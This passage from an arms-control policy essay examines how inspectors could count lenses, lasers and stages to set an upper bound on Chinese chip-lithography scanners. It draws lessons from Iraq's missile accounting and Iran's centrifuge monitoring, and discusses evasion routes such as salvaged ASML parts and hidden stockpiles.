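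UNSCOM then asked outside experts what Iraq had been able to make. They judged that by the end of 1990 it could have assembled a limited number of engines, despite continuing production problems, but could not make gyroscopes or even assemble them from foreign parts. If the experts were right, the supply of imported gyroscopes determined how many complete missiles Iraq could build, and the hundreds of hours spent on melted chambers were less important than they seemed. Such a judgement cannot replace a count, because a country's abilities can improve without outsiders noticing.

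The most practical lesson for a scanner treaty is that a supplier must not destroy modules before inspectors arrive, even if it is trying to comply. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concludes that Iraq's secret destruction of weapons and documents made a full accounting impossible. A Chinese lens maker that discarded its old prototypes a month before the baseline inspection might have nothing to hide, but inspectors would have to add all those lenses to the upper bound.

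### Missing parts and imaginary missiles

When the inspections ended in March 2003, the main open questions about Scuds were:

- two imported missiles
- seven home-made "training" engines, which Iraq said it had destroyed and of which inspectors found no trace
- about 50 warheads, half of them imported
- more than 500 tonnes of propellant that Iraq said it had destroyed
- the turbopumps and other engine components

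In October 2002 the CIA's *Key Judgments* on Iraqi weapons said that gaps in the accounting suggested a hidden force of "up to a few dozen" Scud-type missiles, though the gaps did not prove that Iraq had even one usable missile. The investigation after the invasion found that Iraq had no prohibited weapons, according to Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain*.

Documents that repeated earlier figures sometimes reported missile parts as whole missiles. The Australian Parliament's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* lists nine missiles as unaccounted for, combining the two imported Scuds with the seven training engines. A US Department of Defense web page states that UNSCOM had concluded by 1996 that Iraq had built 80 Scud-like missiles that inspectors could not find. UNSCOM's 1999 report lists no such missiles, but it does list about 80 combustion chambers,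 most of which Iraq had rejected. The figure of 80 missiles probably began as a count of those chambers.

An upper bound on scanners could be misread in the same way. If inspectors announced that China could have built at most 28 scanners and had declared 20, some officials would soon be talking about eight hidden scanners. The inspectorate would do better to publish the list of unexplained parts beside the bound, so that readers could see that the difference came from eight unexplained lenses.

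The papers recovered after the invasion listed all 819 serial numbers, but the Iraq Survey Group judged that the two missing Scuds were still not fully accounted for. It also found signs that Iraq had based its official declaration on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses instead of matching serial numbers, so some of the discrepancies that had worried inspectors may have been honest mistakes. A government that really has nothing left may be unable to find more evidence, and UNMOVIC calls proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

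Two missiles out of 819 is an error of about 0.2%, a smaller percentage error than any scanner count is likely to need. But China plans to make only about five scanners in 2026, so missing two would be an error of 40%. Negotiators could also hardly expect China to accept the powers UNSCOM had, which the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country and which in principle let inspectors go anywhere at any time.

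### Monitoring centrifuge parts in Iran

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a tall, thin rotor. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and pipes draw off the lighter ones that a reactor or bomb needs. Each rotor has one or more thin-walled tubes. In longer rotors, flexible rings called bellows join the tubes and let the rotor bend slightly as it gains speed. The tubes and bellows must be extremely strong and well balanced, and few workshops can make them.

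Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran cut the number of centrifuges it had installed from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and put the surplus in monitored storage. A section of the deal's first annex dealt with the possibility that Iran might build more in secret. For 20 years, Iran would:

- give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an initial inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, and report every change
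- let inspectors count and number them, including those inside finished centrifuges
- declare the places and machines that made them, and allow continuous monitoring of the machines

The annex names three kinds of equipment. Flow-forming machines press a metal cylinder against a spinning core until its wall is thin enough, filament-winding machines wrap carbon fibre into a tube, and mandrels are the cores that give the tubes their shape. (UNSCOM had two flow-forming machines destroyed in Iraq in 1995, because Iraq had acquired them to make combustion chambers.)

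The monitoring of Iran's centrifuge production is the nearest precedent for monitoring lens and laser makers. It combined an opening inventory, a numbered list of parts and surveillance of the equipment that made new ones. It also required choosing k, the number of each part per centrifuge, which varies by model. Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, has four aluminium tubes and three bellows, while the more advanced IR-2m has two carbon-fibre tubes and one bellows. With 1,200 aluminium tubes and 600 bellows, Iran could therefore complete only 200 IR-1s, although the tubes would be enough for 300. The supply of bellows doesn't strictly limit the total number of centrifuges, because a short rotor made from a single tube needs none. Similarly, a scanner can work with one wafer stage rather than two.

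Inspectors can tolerate much larger errors in counting centrifuges than they could in counting scanners. A secret enrichment plant needs hundreds of centrifuges, so inspectors could lose track of a few dozen rotor tubes without much harm, whereas one missing projection lens could mean a whole scanner. But a lens plant is harder to hide or move. Iran moved its production of rotor tubes and bellows from Karaj to other sites within months of a sabotage attack in 2021. A similar move would be very difficult for lens makers because they use large interferometers and ion-beam machines.

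### When the monitoring stopped

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying. In February 2021 it ended the IAEA's access to the monitoring data on centrifuge parts. The cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings and offered to hand them over only if the sanctions were lifted. After the attack on the Karaj workshop that June, the recording from one destroyed camera was missing. In June 2022, Iran removed the cameras. It later let the IAEA put some back at workshops in Isfahan, but again gave it no access to the recordings.

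Inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed at Iran's declared enrichment plants, but they no longer knew how many Iran had made and not installed. The IAEA reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and could not restore it. Even if Iran returned to full compliance, the agency would need a long time to establish a new baseline, which would still be uncertain, and more so the longer the gap in its knowledge lasted.

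In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Israel also hit workshops in Karaj and Tehran that made centrifuge parts. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA the following month. The bombing probably destroyed thousands of centrifuges, but inspectors could not count the losses, just as they could not count the missile parts that Iraq had secretly destroyed. A new inventory in 2026 would have to account for more than five years of production that the IAEA could not track and an unknown number of centrifuges buried in rubble.

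Iraq shows that a government may resume banned work when inspections lapse. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq halted the missile projects it had been concealing in 1992 and 1993 once regular monitoring was fully working. It returned to banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC (2004) reports that Iraq also imported missile parts and materials in those years, some of them for the Al Samoud-2, a missile that inspectors later ruled illegal.

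### What a gap would do to a scanner count

After a gap in inspections, inspectors cannot rely on the supplier's account of what it made, so they have to assume that it made as much as it could. Suppose they have set an upper bound of 28 scanners from the lens records when a dispute shuts them out for two years. When they return, the lens maker declares 12 new lenses. If its plant can make 20 a year on one shift, as the leaked document about Guowang suggests, the bound rises from 28 to 68. If the plant could have run three shifts and tripled its output, the bound rises to 148.

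A gap in only one set of records does less damage. If inspectors had kept access to the laser maker, they could still have used the laser count to set an upper limit on the number of scanners. But a government that expels inspectors from one plant will probably expel them from the others too, as Iran's removal of the cameras suggests. Foreign suppliers' records would continue through the gap, which is another reason to preserve their sales data while Chinese scanners still contain imported parts.

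The lens count would take a very long time to recover, because a lens made during the gap could work for decades without needing anything from its maker. Counting laser chambers would help sooner, at least against a hidden scanner in heavy use, which would keep needing new ones after inspectors returned. Its owner could have stockpiled some during the gap, but five years of heavy use would take about 12 chambers rated for 40 billion pulses each, and the owner would eventually have to order more or leave the scanner idle.

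## Ways to build more scanners than the count allows

To build more scanners than the upper bound allows, a government has to make one of the bound's assumptions false. It can persuade inspectors to subtract modules that still exist, keep modules out of the total, or design a scanner that needs fewer of them. Inspectors can prevent false subtractions by requiring proof for each one. Uncounted modules are a harder problem, and the largest supply of them is probably inside China's imported scanners.

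### False deductions

A lens maker could record good lenses as scrap. If it makes 20 lenses a year and reports a fifth of them as rejects, it can set aside four without help from any other firm. It would have to start before the treaty took effect, because a sudden jump in the reject rate at that point would look suspicious. Inspectors can ask to watch workers destroy each reject, but the maker could smash cheap blanks and keep the good elements. To prevent this, inspectors could have the maker retest the lens, compare its wavefront errors with those on file for that lens, and then watch workers break every element.

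Diverted spare lasers could equip more scanners than that. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. If their owners keep one spare laser for every 20 machines, they have 17 spares, more than three times the number of scanners Aishengna planned to build in 2026. But an owner who gives up a spare to finish a domestic scanner, which may process only a few wafers an hour, risks idling an ASML machine that processes 275. Inspectors could expose the diversion with a rule that a spare laser can leave the store only in exchange for a worn one, which the inspectors would keep or destroy.

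A supplier can also record a module as sold for another use, and may do so in good faith. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes such a case in its April 2026 report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. TSMC made nearly three million chiplets (small dies that go into a larger processor) for the Chinese design firm Sophgo, which passed them on to Huawei. TSMC's order book would have correctly named Sophgo as the buyer. A laser maker could likewise sell ten ArF lasers to a company that makes mask inspection tools, without knowing that they would end up in scanners. If lasers are China's scarcest module, that would add ten scanners. An invoice from a real customer is therefore not enough to justify deducting a laser from the count. Inspectors need to see the laser in the customer's machine and confirm that it is still there the next year.

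### A second production line

Refusing unproven deductions doesn't help inspectors count modules they never knew existed. A hidden lens workshop would allow one extra scanner for every lens it made until the spare lasers and stages ran out, which happens after five scanners in the worked example. If the 84,000 working hours per optical system implied by the Guowang document are a fair guide, making five lenses a year would take about 175 people. The workshop would also need to buy ion-beam machines, an interferometer that can test a complete lens, and large silica blanks. Inspectors would be most likely to find it through those purchases.

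China has already built one lithography machine in secret, a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters revealed it in December 2025, as Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* recounts. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor. Some recruits used aliases inside the building and carried identity cards with false names. The team, which includes former ASML engineers, finished the machine in early 2025. The public learned of it most of a year later, although foreign intelligence services may have known sooner.

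An inspector's list can also omit a production line that isn't secret. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 DUV machines by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). In July, Reuters described a plan for about five machines at Aishengna, which had supposedly taken in teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. SMEE reportedly said at a trade fair in 2026 that its own 28 nm immersion scanner was in the last stage of customer validation.

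If the reports describe one production line, either the plan more than doubled in two months or one of the reports is wrong. If Yuliangsheng and Aishengna have separate lines, their plans add up to 17 machines, not counting SMEE's. The 12 may also include prototypes. TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* notes that nobody has confirmed either account on the record. An inspectorate would have to establish how many integrators there are before it could be sure it knew all their suppliers.

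The list of lens makers is changing too. Huawei's venture arm and a second Huawei-backed fund have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a precision optics firm that Castech spun off in 2022. According to TNW, the second fund paid about $15 million for 37% of the company in 2023, which values the whole firm at roughly $40 million, less than the price of one imported immersion scanner. Zhiqi was therefore probably not producing scanner lenses in quantity in 2023, but a survey of lens makers from a few years ago would have left it out.

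### Stock from before the baseline

The easiest way to cheat is to make modules before the baseline date, when no rule forbids it, and leave them out of the opening declaration. Suppose a lens plant made 20 lenses a year for the four years before the baseline, or 80 in total. If the maker declares only 72, the other eight are enough for eight hidden scanners, provided it also has the lasers and stages.

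Chinese firms already stockpile when they expect restrictions. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly bought enough ASML machines to cover three years of expansion, according to TNW. Hoarding lenses has drawbacks. Each stored lens means one fewer scanner in use, and a lens from 2027 may not fit a scanner designed in 2032. Eight idle lenses could still be worth keeping for a government that expects a treaty to freeze its fleet.

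The evidence against a hidden stock is mostly old paperwork, such as test logs, polishing hours and silica purchases from years when nobody had a reason to falsify them. Inspectors should copy these records as early as possible. Negotiators could also reduce the temptation to hide stock by letting a country keep everything it declares at the baseline. Suppliers would have a strong reason to hide stock if declaring it could lead to its destruction.

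### Modules from imported scanners

Yuliangsheng's scanner has projection lenses made by Zeiss, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. Zeiss told the newspaper that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry insiders said the lenses could be available on China's secondary market. These statements can all be true, since a lens that Zeiss sold to ASML years ago can be resold. If all 12 machines planned for 2026 had such lenses, inspectors who counted only the output of Chinese lens makers would set the limit on scanners 12 too low.

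Fabs seldom replace a projection lens, so a Zeiss immersion lens on the secondary market most likely came out of a dismantled scanner. Zeiss and ASML should have its serial number and know which machine it was in. Inspectors with access to a Yuliangsheng scanner could therefore trace its lens quite easily. They would learn much less from the lens's last invoice, because intermediaries often hide the final buyer.

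The builders of the EUV prototype salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries. Older ASML equipment was still being auctioned in China in October 2025, and TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* names Alibaba Auction as one of the platforms. A team of about 100 recent graduates takes components apart and reassembles them while a camera films each desk. Inspectors could use those recordings to see which modules the team had dismantled, if the recordings still existed and China handed them over.

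Accounts differ on how well the prototype works. Reuters' sources called it operational, meaning that it generates EUV light, but said it had not made a chip. Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, calls a prototype built from scavenged parts a nonfunctional patchwork. Reuters and Jacobs may be describing different machines, because Tom's Hardware treats a story about a prototype with an intercepted Cymer light source as separate from the Reuters investigation. Jacobs argues that salvaged hardware is little use without ASML's software and its suppliers' knowledge. The argument is persuasive for EUV, since no Chinese fab has ever run an EUV scanner.

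This argument is less persuasive for immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* cites a Financial Times report that fabs have bought wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control subsystems on secondary markets. Some of the parts came from scanners that dealers had dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated them. Engineers who can do this for an ASML machine have many of the skills needed to build a working scanner around a second-hand lens.

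### How many scanners salvage could add

Salvage could be the largest gap in the count because there are so many imported scanners. Five per cent of the estimated 343 is 17, as many scanners as Aishengna and Yuliangsheng together plan for 2026. The estimate excludes scanners in foreign-owned fabs in China. Tom's Hardware finds it plausible but questions some of the group's other numbers.

However, dismantling a working scanner doesn't increase the number of scanners in the country. The new machine gains a lens and the old one loses it, and the owner has probably exchanged a fast scanner for a slow one. An owner who only wanted to equip a secret fab would do better to move the whole ASML machine there. Salvage adds to the total when the lens was not in use:

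- **Retired machines.** By the Centre for Technology & Statecraft's figures, 298 of the 343 belong to three fairly recent models. Many of the other 45 are presumably older, and if a third of them no longer run, they could supply 15 lenses.
- **Machines from abroad.** Used NXT:1980Di scanners are readily available, according to Tom's Hardware. A buyer who cannot get an export licence could have an intermediary dismantle one and ship the parts separately.

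The American Enterprise Institute warned of this route but still considers buying a complete machine much easier, so it would control whole machines first. That is sensible export policy while complete machines are for sale. A treaty that stopped those sales would make the harder route more attractive.

The intermediaries do not have to be obscure. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the American toolmaker Lam Research may have shifted some of its sales between 2023 and 2024 from restricted Chinese firms to newer substitutes not yet restricted. Inspectors who searched only for known scanner makers among the buyers would miss firms like these. They would need ASML's list of immersion scanners worldwide, and would have to ask what happened to each one that a fab outside China had sold or scrapped.

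### Is a rebuilt scanner a new one?

A firm could take the lens from a retired ASML scanner, put it in a new frame with a Chinese laser and Chinese stages, and call the result a domestic machine. ASML's list would still contain the old scanner, and the firm might say it had only repaired the old one.

The simplest rule is to identify a scanner by its projection lens, for the same reasons that the lens is a good unit to count. Under this rule, an ASML scanner with a second-hand stage and a new laser is still the same scanner. The domestic machine in the example counts as the old scanner in a new location, and the old scanner's frame no longer counts. If a fab puts a new Chinese lens into an ASML scanner, inspectors register a new scanner and ask to see the lens that was removed. A rule based on nameplates would be easier to abuse, because a firm could keep the plate on an empty frame and use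 the lens elsewhere.

Inspectors would still count the rebuilt machine among those completed since the baseline and record its lens as salvaged. The lens rule only prevents them from counting the same scanner twice in the fleet total.

No rule about a scanner's identity covers upgrades. If second-hand stages and sensors raised the output of the 343 imported scanners by 5%, that would have the same effect as adding 17 scanners, but the count would not change. Tom's Hardware notes that a like-for-like replacement is hard to tell from an upgrade, especially when the vendor doesn't do the work. A treaty that limits chip output therefore needs to record each scanner's speed as well as its existence.

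### Checking the imported fleet

Inspectors can confirm that a scanner still has its lens by watching it expose a wafer. If 17 of the 343 had lost their lenses, checking 55 machines at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If five had, the same confidence would take 154 checks. If only one had, it would take 326, and checking all 343 would be little extra work.

A scanner that is out of order is harder to check, because inspectors would have to open it. Inspectors also need to arrive with little warning, because an owner with months to prepare could move a laser from one site to another in time for each visit. At present, American officials who want to check equipment in China need permission from the Chinese authorities, may wait weeks or months for it, and travel with a security escort, according to a congressional letter that the House Select Committee on the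 CCP quotes. A lens would be much harder to move between sites, because engineers have to realign the scanner after installing a lens. Numbered seals on the lens housing would make this harder still.

The vendor's engineers may notice dismantling before inspectors do. PurePC's *Chińscy inżynierowie rzekomo uszkodzili maszynę litograficzną ASML DUV podczas próby inżynierii wstecznej* repeats a story from The National Interest that Chinese engineers damaged an older ASML scanner while taking it apart, then called ASML to repair it. The technicians supposedly realised at once what had happened. ASML has not confirmed the story, so it is weak evidence that this happened, but it is a plausible example of what a service visit can reveal.

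### Designs that avoid a counted module

A redesign can make the bound too low even if every record is accurate. Inspectors can allow for the obvious changes in advance by assuming one stage per scanner and considering whether two scanners could share a laser.

Particle accelerators would be a bigger change for EUV, because one entry in a register of light sources could then stand for several scanners. The American company xLight is developing an accelerator that would generate EUV light and send it to ASML scanners around a fab, according to the AI Futures Project. A group associated with Tsinghua University is working on a different design and has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiong'an, near Beijing. Its ring would be 100 to 150 metres around, according to Tom's Hardware, or roughly 32 to 48 metres across. A building of that size is much easier to find than a laser cabinet.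 Each scanner would still need its own set of projection mirrors, so a count of mirrors would remain valid.

Electron-beam machines need neither the laser nor the projection lens. They draw the pattern directly on the wafer with a beam of electrons, without a mask. PurePC mentions one at Zhejiang University with a precision of 0.6 nm. These machines are not scanners, so they would not invalidate an upper bound on scanners, but they would give a country another way to print chips. They are far too slow for volume production because they draw the features one after another. It might still be worth registering them under a treaty if a few thousand chips are a concern.

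### How hidden modules give themselves away

Once the slack is used up, a cheat who makes modules in secret needs matching numbers of lasers, lenses and stages. That requirement is a good defence against secret production, but it does little against salvage because a dismantled ASML scanner supplies all three.

Inspectors can also compare the records of the lens maker, the integrator and the fabs. Suppose the lens maker records 28 deliveries, the integrator records 27 arrivals and 24 finished scanners, and the fabs have 24 scanners. One lens has disappeared between the lens maker and the integrator, and the integrator should be able to show inspectors the three lenses that are not in finished scanners. To hide a lens after delivery, a cheat has to alter at least two firms' records, and possibly those of a haulier, an insurer and a bank. If the lens maker never records a lens, there is no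 such discrepancy, so inspectors also need cameras at the test stand.

Employees may know about such a lens. The House Select Committee on the CCP has recommended that Congress reward people who report export control violations, and a treaty could offer similar rewards and a safe place to live. An informant in China would take a very serious risk, but people with direct knowledge of the EUV project have talked to Reuters, and others told the Financial Times about the Zeiss lenses.

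Huawei keeps the teams on the EUV project apart so that few employees know its full scope. This hides a project's purpose better than it hides how many parts are made. Even without knowing where the lenses go, a technician who tests them could notice that 32 passed in a year when the company declared 28, but only if the technician knew the declared total. If the treaty required each supplier to post its declared totals inside the plant, every employee who handled the modules could check those totals.

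### When one government controls all the records

These checks work best against a firm that is cheating on its own. If the Chinese state ordered the three module makers, the integrator and the fab to leave the same ten scanners and their parts out of their ledgers, the ledgers would still match, and inspectors could not detect the omission by comparing them.

Managers at five or more firms would still have to know about such an order, and each firm would need a second, accurate set of records so that its engineers could trace faults and order spares. The plan would also have to begin before inspectors had copied the old records or installed cameras. A government might well accept these difficulties to get ten extra scanners.

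The history of nuclear inspections suggests that inspectors are unlikely to discover such a scheme from accounting records. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA learned that Syria had apparently been building a reactor only after Israel bombed it in 2007 and the United States shared its intelligence the next year. In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about its plant at Fordow, apparently because it knew that the United States, Britain and France had discovered it. Their leaders exposed the plant publicly a few days later.

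Inspectors have sometimes caught false declarations by using evidence that the government could not alter, such as physical samples and information about foreign sales. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In 1995 UNSCOM could not account for about 17 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for bacteria, that Iraq had imported, and Iraq admitted that July that it had made biological weapons agents. The equivalent evidence for scanners would be the serial numbers on Zeiss lenses, ASML's sales records, and more chips than the declared scanners could have produced.

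Intelligence agencies may find a hidden scanner harder to detect than a hidden nuclear plant. A lens workshop looks like any other precision factory from above, and a single scanner fits inside an existing chip plant. The agencies would probably have to rely on informants and intercepted messages. This evidence can be inconclusive, as it was for the American suspicions in 2026 about an EUV machine in China. A government may also refuse to reveal its source, even to inspectors.

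Inspectors therefore need the right to visit an undeclared site within days of a tip. With a few months' notice, an owner could dismantle a scanner and move it, though the reinforced floor and the opening for the laser's beam tube might remain. If every declared scanner has a registered lens number and address, finding a single scanner at any other address proves a violation, so inspectors who arrive in time don't need to reconstruct production totals.
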